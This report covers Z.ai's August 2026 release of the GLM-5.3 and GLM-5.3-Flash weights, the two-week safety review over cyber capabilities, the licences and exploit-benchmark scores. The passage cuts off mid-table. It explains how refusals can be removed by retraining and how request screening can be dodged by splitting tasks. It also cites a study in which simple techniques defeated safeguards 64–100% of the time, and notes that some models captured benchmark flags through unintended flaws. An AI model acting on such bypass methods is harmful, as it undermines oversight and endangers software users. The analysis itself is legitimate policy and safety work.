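# Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3-Flash weights and its safety review of GLM-5.3

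## The two models and the order in which their weights came out

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released two AI models with almost the same name. It began selling GLM-5.3, its flagship model for programming, as an online service on 14 August, but held back the weights, the files that would let outsiders run the model on their own machines. GLM-5.3 had become better at finding and attacking software flaws than Z.ai expected, and the company wanted two more weeks for a safety review. On 26 August, with that review still open, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, and published its weights the same day. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 two days later, on 28 August.

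Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu AI, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had risen more than 2,000% by late June. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* links that rise to GLM-5.2, the previous flagship. Z.ai had released that model's weights under the MIT license, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Given that record, even a two-week delay stood out, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for German IT professionals, considers the real news to be that a company so inclined to publish quickly postponed a release because of cyber capabilities at all.

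### Open weights

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file and sell access to the model, or publish the file for download, in which case the model is said to have open weights.

The choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights determines which safeguards remain. When Z.ai hosts a model, every request passes through its machines, so the company can screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and patch or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without these safeguards, or, as Cornelißen puts it, without a provider's block. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model do come with the weights, but the new holder can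 weaken or remove them with further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X on launch day that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

A developer also cannot take back weights once it has published them. Z.ai could delete its page on Hugging Face, the site where it posts its models, but copies that people had already downloaded would still work. If someone discovered a dangerous capability a month later, Z.ai could not update or disable those copies. A safety review meant to change what outsiders receive therefore has to happen before the upload.

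Defenders also benefit when no provider can block their requests. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help.

### From a flaw to an attack

Z.ai's review concerned two easily confused skills, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone make the program do something it shouldn't. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work.

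Suppose a program for opening pictures reserves too little memory when a picture has unusual dimensions. Someone reading the source code may suspect the mistake and check by constructing such a picture and seeing whether the program crashes. A crash is weaker evidence than it looks, because many crashes are duplicates or don't affect security. The researchers behind CyberGym, a test of this skill that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, sorted 759 raw crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about). noze's *GLM-5.3* singles out this ratio as the one that matters to anyone who has to process such reports.

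To run instructions of their choosing on a machine, an attacker needs a malformed picture that does more than crash the program. It has to overwrite memory in a controlled way and get past modern software's defences against such attacks. Security researchers call the result arbitrary code execution, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* ranks it as the most severe outcome in exploitation tests. A real operation against a company would usually need several such steps in a row, plus a way in and a way to stay unnoticed.

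Maintainers can repair a confirmed flaw without anyone building an exploit for it. A model that is strong at finding and confirming flaws but weak at exploiting them is therefore relatively more useful to defenders, provided they find the flaw first and the repair reaches users. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

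### GLM-5.3: an old base with new training

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one) across a very large corpus of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little ability to carry out tasks. For GLM-5, the first model in the current line, the GLM-5 Team's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) puts the corpus at 28.5 trillion tokens, a total that includes a middle stage that taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training starts with worked examples and moves on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

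According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. Z.ai trained it in many more practice environments, which are simulated workspaces with a task in them. In one example from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model was given a machine-learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output had not got worse. Z.ai's staff could not build enough environments by hand, so AI agents built many of them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable, and its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected a task left untouched or unfinished.

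Axios writes that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA stresses that GLM-5.3 was never a dedicated cybersecurity model and that its security abilities appeared as its software training grew. The two accounts are compatible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and did, but had not planned for how much its ability to build exploits would improve too.

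Because of the shared base, Z.ai was holding back only the effect of some further training in August, since outsiders had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June. That training took much less computing than a new model would have, but it apparently made a considerable difference to what the model can do to software.

### GLM-5.3-Flash: a new base under a familiar name

GLM-5.3-Flash is a separate model, not a compressed GLM-5.3, although AI companies usually use "Flash" for the light version of a bigger model. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes a different internal design and a new pre-training run on 30 trillion tokens of text and visual material. Flash takes images and video as input, whereas GLM-5.3 takes only text. Flash has 45 layers (the processing steps each token passes through in turn), compared with 78 in GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

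The largest change is in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the text before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in long documents. GLM-5.3 already reduces this by comparing each token with only a limited selection of earlier ones. Flash combines that method with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of the full record. Z.ai reports that this cuts attention computation per layer to about a third of GLM-5.3's, and the memory for past text to less than a quarter.

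Flash has a different base and different pre-training data from GLM-5.3, so the cyber abilities of one model are a poor guide to those of the other. Decisions about release policy therefore require testing Flash itself. If Flash were a shrunken GLM-5.3, one could guess that it had the same abilities in weaker form, and the review of the full model would provide some evidence about both.

### How large the models are

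Both models are mixtures of experts. Most of each layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time, plus one that is always on. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, since all the experts have to be available. The number of active parameters, those used to process a given token, largely determines how much computation it needs. Flash has 320 billion parameters in total, with 18 billion active. The full model has about 40 billion active.

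Sources give three figures for the full model's total number of parameters. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie put it at 743 billion, according to KrASIA, and vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a set-up guide for a widely used program that runs models, gives the same number. The technical report *GLM-5* gives 744 billion for the first model of the line. Hugging Face displays 753 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives the exact count for the published GLM-5.2 files as 753,329,940,480.

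The gap between 744 billion and 753 billion parameters seems to come mainly from an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up output. Using the layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists, the 78 main layers and the two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back add up to roughly 743.4 billion. If the extra layer is built like the others, it adds about 10 billion, which brings the total almost exactly to the published 753 billion. So 753 billion is the size of the whole download, and 743 billion is the model without the extra layer. The remaining step to 744 billion is about half a billion parameters that GLM-5.2 saves by sharing a small component between layers. According to a note in the technical report, the 744 billion includes the extra layer but leaves out the two tables. However, the layer sizes don't support including the extra layer, and the tables are too small to explain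 the gap, since a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens with 6,144 numbers for each gives only 1.9 billion parameters across both.

None of this changes what the model can do, but its size limits who can run it. For GLM-5.2 in a reduced-precision format, vLLM recommends a server with eight data-centre graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Companies, hosting services, universities and well-funded attackers can run a model of this size more easily than a hobbyist can. Flash is less than half the size, which makes it easier to run.

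### The dates

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT license |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 by subscription and API (access for other companies' software) and promises the weights in two weeks |
| 20 August | An unnamed provider offers a free model, "Ox Alpha", on OpenRouter and OpenCode |
| 26 August | Z.ai identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and publishes its weights under the MIT license |
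| 26 or 27 August | Z.ai gives notice of the date for the GLM-5.3 weights |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 under a licence of its own |

Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, though Z.ai reserved the most sensitive security functions for selected partners and verified users, an arrangement known as trusted access. The public could not download the model's weights during the two-week review.

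Flash, more unusually, was offered to the public anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha. On 23 August, three days into the trial, SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that no company had admitted to building it. Programmers who used it did not know who was receiving their code. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, offered it free until 24 August. OpenCode, an open-source programming assistant, promised a free week and advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day. *GLM-5.3-Flash* says the trial was meant to gather user feedback and describes the model as the most popular of the week, with all the traffic running on Chinese AI chips.

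The trial gave Z.ai about six days of heavy public use before it released the weights, while it could still withdraw the model. This offered some protection against major surprises, but it was a poor substitute for a security evaluation. People who want help with a website do not test whether a model can write exploits, and anyone who did would have had little reason to tell an anonymous provider.

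The sources are inconsistent about two dates. Flash launched on 26 August, but Cornelißen writes that it was available from 27 August, the day TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) appeared. The other inconsistency concerns whether Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights when it said it would. Cornelißen's article says near the start that the announced date passed ("verstrich"), as if the company had missed it, but near the end that Z.ai delivered as announced. The second statement is right. Z.ai promised the weights "in two weeks" in its launch text, which SemiAnalysis quotes, and two weeks from 14 August is 28 August.

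## What Z.ai's announcements, documentation and licences say

Z.ai explained the delay to GLM-5.3 in a launch post, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and on X the same day. A model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face, accompanied the weights. Flash has its own documentation, and Z.ai released the two models under different licences. The company was fairly open about why it held back GLM-5.3 but disclosed very little about what its review found, and its documentation of Flash does not discuss the findings.

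### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

The model card *GLM-5.3* gives a one-sentence explanation: "As we scaled post-training, cyber capability developed faster than we expected." Readers can see how much GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in three security tests, but the card does not state how much improvement Z.ai had expected or what level of capability would have worried the company.

The card reports the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", meaning the later steps between noticing a flaw and having a working attack. This is compatible with Z.ai's admission at launch that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, because the card is describing improvement rather than the level reached. GLM-5.2 had been so weak at building exploits that its successor could more than double its scores and still trail the leading US models.

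Z.ai also used this capability to sell the model. The card lists it and coding as the two improvements, and KrASIA quotes co-founder Tang Jie describing GLM-5.3 on X as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense". Z.ai's expression of surprise is weak evidence on its own, because the company had a commercial interest in customers believing that GLM-5.3 was unexpectedly good at security work. It could still honestly regard the ability as both valuable and dangerous.

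Z.ai released the weights anyway, arguing that they would help defenders. In a post that Axios quotes, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield". An attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get into a system. Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, so anyone can search its code for flaws. Z.ai appears to mean that defenders should have an equally open tool for searching it. But attackers can download the same tool, and Z.ai acknowledged in the post that it could not control what people did with it.

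Defenders could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, so the argument depends on what the weights add. With the weights, defenders can examine confidential code without sending it to an outside company, and no provider can block their requests. Z.ai could have given selected organisations both advantages by sharing the weights privately, but small projects without connections to the company would probably have missed out.

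On launch day Z.ai also opened a programme in which maintainers of open-source projects can have a GLM model scan their code. This gave them some chance to find flaws before outsiders could run GLM-5.3 unsupervised. Two weeks is a short head start, though, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it.

### What the review was meant to do

TechNode's account of Z.ai's plan mentions only additional safety evaluation, while Axios and KrASIA also report that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards. Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it. Strengthening safeguards means changing the model, or the systems around it, to make misuse harder. An evaluation can lead a company not to release a model, whereas a company that strengthens a model's safeguards usually intends to release it.

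Z.ai set the release date before it had done this work, and the press accounts include no condition that the model had to meet first. The fixed date suggests that Z.ai expected to go ahead, though it could have postponed again if its testers had found something alarming.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai planned to carry out the evaluation with vetted security partners, but neither that article nor the model card names them. Outsiders therefore can't ask the partners how much access they had, whether two weeks was enough, or whether Z.ai acted on what they reported. Outsiders also can't tell whether the partners were independent of Z.ai or customers with an interest in the model's success.

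### Trusted access

Axios and KrASIA describe Z.ai's trusted access scheme differently. Axios writes that the scheme gives only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. KrASIA writes that the scheme restricts only the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, which are available to both verified users and selected partners. KrASIA's account fits better with the fact that ordinary subscribers could use GLM-5.3 from launch day for as little as $18 a month. Axios may be describing the scheme's top tier.

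The knowledge that lets a language model explain a crash to a maintainer also helps it turn the crash into an attack, so its host can't switch off hacking separately. But the host can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. For example, it might block a request for a working exploit against a particular program if it comes from an ordinary account, but allow it from a security firm that the host has checked. Z.ai's scheme presumably works this way, although neither Axios nor KrASIA describes the mechanism.

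A third-party demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces a Z.ai application form. The form is addressed to organisations working in "AI, cybersecurity, research, and technology". That would include most of the technology industry, so any real selection would depend on how Z.ai vets applicants.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their permanent restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones. From 28 August, anyone with a suitable server could run GLM-5.3 without applying to Z.ai. The scheme could still keep some functions from attackers who lacked one and relied on Z.ai's service, but only until another company hosted the model with fewer restrictions.

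### The safeguards Z.ai described

Three days after the launch, ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) listed the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks.

Screening happens before the model starts work. Typically, a filter or a smaller model reads each request and blocks those that look dangerous. An attacker can try to get around it by splitting a job into requests that look harmless individually. Monitoring can catch some of these cases because it follows the work across requests. A session in which the model reads a program's source code, crashes the program and then starts writing code to get past its memory defences forms a recognisable pattern, even if each request could have come from a maintainer.

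Of the three protections, only the trained refusals come with the download. Another company that hosts GLM-5.3 can choose whether to add its own screening and monitoring. So for the public release, hardening GLM-5.3 mostly meant strengthening its refusals or otherwise changing the weights to make the model less useful to attackers.

Someone can defeat a refusal by retraining the model or by rewording the request until the model complies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

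If Z.ai had already added all three protections by 17 August, as ChinaTechNews reported, it had at least some of them in place early in the review, and perhaps before the launch. The released model's refusal of some requests is therefore not evidence that the review changed it.

### What Z.ai published when the review ended

noze compared the release with the August announcement and found two additions: the text of the licence and the footnotes that explain how Z.ai ran its benchmarks. The model card contains no results from the safety review. Z.ai does not mention the review in the card, or the delay, and the card has no pass mark, no description of safeguards and no list of changes to the model.

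The card contains scores on 16 benchmarks, three of which concern security. All 16 measure how well the model performs tasks, not how often it refuses harmful requests or how much effort it takes to overcome a refusal. The card omits the safety review, though it is detailed enough that its footnotes explain which download address Z.ai added to fix a failed software installation in two benchmark tasks. For further reading, the card refers to the technical report on GLM-5, which covers that earlier model and not the August review.

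The model card for the released weights gives the same scores for CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the three security tests, as KrASIA reported at launch. Z.ai may have released exactly the model it had tested before the launch, in which case any hardening during the two weeks affected only its own service. Alternatively, it may have changed the weights and kept the old scores. That would make the card a less reliable guide to the released model, because a model with stronger refusals would probably decline some exploit-building tasks and score lower. Z.ai may also have repeated the tests after making changes and got identical results, but this is unlikely. The ExploitGym score, for example, is a count of solved tasks from a single run, and such counts usually vary a little between runs.

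Cornelißen, who consulted the launch post, the model card and the licence, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. He also writes that Z.ai hardened the model and delivered it as announced, but the model card confirms only the delivery.

Z.ai may have had good reasons to keep part of the review private. A list of the requests that got past the safeguards would help attackers, and the partners may have found software flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. These reasons don't apply to basic facts such as how many partners took part, whether they tested a version with its refusals removed, and what result would have stopped the release. Testing without refusals is especially relevant for open weights, because a determined attacker will remove them.

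Sources disagree about how long the review lasted. Cornelißen dates the release of the GLM-5.3 weights to 28 August, while noze dates it to 25 August, which would mean that Z.ai finished its review before it released Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* supports the later date, because it reports the release of the Flash weights but still lists the GLM-5.3 weights as due and their licence as unannounced. noze took its information from Hugging Face on 2 September, and the earlier date may be when Z.ai created the page or uploaded files to it privately.

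### The missing threshold and the Seoul commitments

Some AI companies decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without particular protections. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of cyber capability and ties safeguards to them. Such thresholds let outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule, even if they think the rule is too lax. Z.ai does not refer to any such threshold in the GLM-5.3 model card, and none appears in the press accounts of the delay. "Faster than we expected" is a different standard, because whether a model surprises its developer does not determine whether it is dangerous.

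Z.ai promised to set risk thresholds in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul under the name Zhipu AI. It was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess their models before deployment, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Finally, they agreed to explain publicly how they were implementing the commitments and how outsiders were involved in assessing risks. The commitments are voluntary and unenforceable.

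Z.ai's conduct in August fits some of these promises. It treated the release of weights as needing its own assessment, planned to involve outside partners, and publicly explained the delay. ChinaTechNews quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai has not publicly explained the result. The commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. That exception could cover the details of an exploit, but it probably doesn't cover the pass mark for a review. Z.ai also deployed GLM-5.3 to paying customers on 14 August, before the additional evaluation, although it had run its security benchmarks by then.

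### What Z.ai wrote about Flash

The documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* covers the model's internal design, price and performance on Chinese chips, and includes sample instructions for tasks such as editing a video, building a restaurant scene in 3D and analysing a company's accounts. It does not mention cyber risk, a safety review or why Z.ai released the weights at once. The word "risks" appears only in two sample instructions, where the user asks Flash to list the uncertainties left in a slide presentation and in a financial report.

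When Z.ai compares Flash with GLM-5.3 on the page, it mainly says that Flash needs less computation and memory for long texts and gives subscribers three times as much use out of their plan. For coding and similar work, it compares Flash with GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It does not compare Flash's security skills with those of any other model, and none of the page's numerical scores comes from CyberGym, ExploitGym or ExploitBench.

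The only testing before release that the page describes is the anonymous trial as Ox Alpha, which Z.ai says was meant to gather user feedback. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a survey of new open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) see a marketing advantage in the trial, because people spent days guessing who had built the model, which created excitement. They also say it made it harder to accuse Z.ai of tuning the model for benchmarks, because users had formed an opinion before they saw any scores. The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves safety.

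Z.ai may have delayed GLM-5.3 but not Flash because Flash fell below the level at which the company became concerned. Others have inferred this explanation, which is not in the documentation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* discusses the delay of GLM-5.3 at length but reports the Flash release without giving a safety reason for it. Z.ai may have tested Flash privately and found it much weaker at exploitation. It may also have paid less attention to the security skills of a model it was promoting for low cost and visual work. By 26 August the review of GLM-5.3 was nearly over, so Z.ai may have seen little point in delaying a smaller model for two days.

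The omission matters more because Z.ai itself attributed GLM-5.3's cyber skills largely to better and longer training in software engineering. Flash scores almost as high as GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. If coding skill brings cyber skill with it, Flash's smaller size would not have been enough to show that it was harmless.

### The two licences

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT License, a short standard licence that programmers have used for decades. Zro, a small hosting service, reproduces the MIT text for both models on its *Model licenses* page. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open", with "no regional limits". Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, in English and Chinese. According to noze, it follows the MIT text almost word for word apart from one added condition.

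| Subject | MIT License (GLM-5.2, Flash) | GLM-5.3 License |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use, copy, change, pass on and sell | The same, with explicit permission to run, deploy and fine-tune the model |
| Material covered | Software and its documentation | Weights, parameters, configuration files, and code for running and training the model |
| Commercial use | No restriction | No restriction, except for some very large companies that host models or have affiliates that do |
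| Review by Z.ai | None | Those companies must pass one before any commercial use |
| Cyber misuse | No term | No term |

The GLM-5.3 License names weights and fine-tuning in its wording on permission and material, so users don't have to argue that a file of numbers counts as software. The MIT License can leave this in doubt because it was written for ordinary programs and mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning.

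The added condition applies only to companies that meet two tests. The company or an affiliate must run a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The company and its affiliates must also have combined revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. A company that meets both tests must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses GLM-5.3 "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, that phrase includes internal work, so a large cloud provider would have to pass the review before its own programmers could use the model on a commercial product, even if it never offered GLM-5.3 to customers.

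The clause affects few other companies. A bank with $50 billion in revenue can use GLM-5.3 on its own code if neither it nor any affiliate sells access to models. A start-up can host the model for thousands of customers because its revenue is too low for the clause to apply. noze also lists exceptions for products that build the model into a particular feature and for services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

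The uncertain cases involve affiliates. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence does not define the word, although Chinese law defines the corresponding term in the Chinese text. A small hosting company that belongs to a large group would probably have to count the whole group's revenue. It is less clear whether it would have to count the revenue of a large cloud provider that owns only a minority stake in it.

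Zro describes the licence as adding terms on commercial use and safety. The safety part can only be the security review, since noze found no other added condition. In this review Z.ai examines a customer, unlike in August, when it examined its own model. Z.ai may set the scope and method of the customer review, provided it does so reasonably.

Such a clause could reduce misuse, because large cloud providers can reach many users and Z.ai could insist that they screen requests and monitor accounts before offering GLM-5.3. But the licence does not require this, and the revenue threshold is poorly suited to preventing misuse. Large providers usually have security departments already, while a small host that advertises an unrestricted model is more likely to attract attackers and does not have to pass any review.

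The clause makes more sense as a way to gain influence over the largest potential competitors in hosting. Other Chinese developers have also introduced commercial restrictions. According to Brand and Lambert, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or fine-tuning of it need a commercial agreement with its developer, and MiniMax M3's licence requires one above a certain revenue. The MiniMax licence also prohibits particular uses, so Z.ai had a recent example of a use restriction when it wrote its own licence, but it chose not to ban unauthorised attacks on computer systems.

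A ban of this kind would have meant that the licence was not open source under the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. But Z.ai had already given up that status for GLM-5.3. noze notes that the security review alone puts GLM-5.3's licence outside the definition, because it makes some uses depend on Z.ai's approval.

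A ban would also have had limited effect. A licence permits uses that the rights holder could otherwise forbid, and the rights holder can sue anyone who goes beyond those terms. This works against an identifiable company with assets. A criminal group that breaks into computers is already committing a crime, so breaching a contract or copyright is unlikely to deter it. Z.ai would also have to find out that the attackers had used GLM-5.3, which is difficult when they run the model on their own machines. In some countries, it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights.

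Still, a misuse clause could have affected businesses that operate openly. Z.ai could have demanded that a company stop selling a version of GLM-5.3 tuned for break-ins, or asked Hugging Face to remove such a version. GLM-5.3's licence gives Z.ai no contractual ground for either step. The MIT License gives it none for Flash, and has no provision for withdrawing the permission later.

Z.ai has more power over people who use its own service. They accept its *Terms of Use* by using it. The terms include the company's guidelines and other rules, including any it may publish later. Companies that connect their software to the service must accept additional rules. Z.ai can enforce all of these by closing accounts, without going to court. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it at home is not using the service, so they only have to comply with the licence.

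## Z.ai's own measurements of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities

Z.ai published no results from its August review, so its public evidence about GLM-5.3's cyber skills consists of scores on three benchmarks and a field trial with Chinese security teams. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. ExploitGym tests whether it can turn a crash caused by such a flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench measures how far it gets towards exploiting a well-defended part of a web browser.

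| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks (3.3%) | 105 (12.1%) | 181 (20.8%) | 216 (24.9%) |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks (4.5%) | 130 (15.0%) | 247 (28.4%) | 293 (33.7%) |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

The ExploitGym percentages are out of the 869 tasks Z.ai used. GLM-5.3 matched the leading US models on CyberGym. On the two exploit tests, it scored far higher than GLM-5.2 but well below the US models.

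### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by Google's automatic testing service, OSS-Fuzz, and since fixed. For each flaw, the model receives the source code from before the fix and a short description, which typically covers the flaw's type, cause and rough location. The model must then write an input that triggers the flaw. The test programs contain sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program with an error report when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it sets off a sanitizer in the old version but not in the repaired one, which shows that the model hit the right flaw.

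Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* presents the result as "vulnerability discovery", but the model is given a description of what to look for. CyberGym also has a harder setting without the description. noze cites results for an older model, GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 9.4% of tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% therefore doesn't mean it would find 84.5% of the unknown flaws in a program. The test is also largely limited to memory errors in C and C++ code, so it leaves out flaws such as a website letting users read each other's messages.

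GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 is too small to be meaningful. It is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran each task only once, and such totals vary from run to run. If the tasks are independent trials, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is about twice the lead.

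Both models attempted the same tasks, so this calculation may overstate the uncertainty. Even allowing for that, a lead of 11 tasks would be statistically significant only if the models' results differed on about 30 tasks or fewer. Each model failed roughly 240 tasks, so they would have had to fail nearly all the same ones.

Z.ai has also published two different scores for GLM-5.3: 84.5% and, according to the AI vendor EvoLink, 83.5% in the company's Chinese documentation. The lower score would place it just behind both US models. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 is much more certain than its ranking against those models. At 84.5%, it solved about 110 more tasks than GLM-5.2, far more than chance would explain.

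CyberGym no longer separates the strongest models well. When Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025, their best result was 22%. Several models now score around 80% or higher, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 crashed the program in 99.4% of tasks, counting crashes caused by flaws other than the intended one.

The test conditions make small differences even harder to interpret. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 unlimited time and placed it inside the container, an isolated workspace, that held the target program. In the original design, the model sends its inputs to a separate container and receives the program's output. Direct access may make it easier to investigate a failed attempt. To prevent cheating, Z.ai removed the code's version history, which could have revealed the fix, and blocked all but a few essential websites. As of 18 August, noze could not find GLM-5.3 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, although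 Zhipu AI had submitted earlier models, including GLM-5.1, which scored 68.7%.

### ExploitGym

The tasks in ExploitGym start roughly where CyberGym's end. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges an outsider should not have. To prove the exploit works, the model must submit a "flag", a secret string that it can read only with those privileges. The targets are ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

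A model can also capture the flag by attacking a different, easier flaw, so an AI judge accepts each attempt only if the model used the intended one. GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags but used the intended flaw for only four of them (36.4%). The highest rate for any model was 83.1%. noze attributes these rates to ExploitBench, but they come from ExploitGym. Z.ai does not state in its footnotes whether GLM-5.3's totals include only attempts that a judge accepted.

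The standard version of the test turns off several common defences, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with these defences on. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's predecessor to Mythos 5, and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai doesn't mention the defences in its footnotes, so it presumably used the standard version. If so, GLM-5.3's 130 successes don't mean it could break into 130 programs as people normally install them.

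In some ways, the percentages understate what the models can do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect model might score well below 100%. Each model also had only one attempt per task, whereas a real attacker can try again.

The original benchmark has 898 tasks, and Z.ai does not explain why it used 869. The difference has little effect on the result, since GLM-5.3's 130 successes are 15.0% of 869 and 14.5% of 898.

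Z.ai's time limits apply to an estimated running time. This is the time each model would have taken to generate its text at a speed published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, plus the time spent on everything else, such as running programs. Z.ai assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, so two hours of text generation alone gave GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 288,000.

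This method stops a busy server from lowering a model's score, but it lets a faster model do more work within the same limit. That is reasonable for measuring how much an attacker can achieve in a given time, but less useful for comparing skill. Speed alone does not explain GLM-5.3's advantage over Kimi K3. In six hours Kimi K3 had about 864,000 tokens, slightly more than GLM-5.3 had in two, and it solved 70 tasks to GLM-5.3's 105.

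Z.ai does not report GLM-5.2's output speed, so faster output could explain part of the rise from 29 tasks to 105. It probably explains little of it, because GLM-5.2 solved only ten more tasks with three times as much time.

The footnotes also leave out how Z.ai obtained the US models' results and whether it adjusted their time limits in the same way. But the gap is large enough that even considerable differences in testing would not close it. GLM-5.3 solved fewer tasks in six hours than either US model did in two. The extra time raised its total by 24%, compared with about 36% for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that GLM-5.3 got stuck more often on hard tasks and was not just slower.

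### ExploitBench

A test that only counts finished exploits can't distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that never gets started. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, therefore split exploitation into 16 capabilities and test them on 41 known flaws in V8. They arrange the capabilities in five levels:

| Level, from lowest to highest | What the model must do | Capabilities |
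|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Run the faulty part of the code | 2 |
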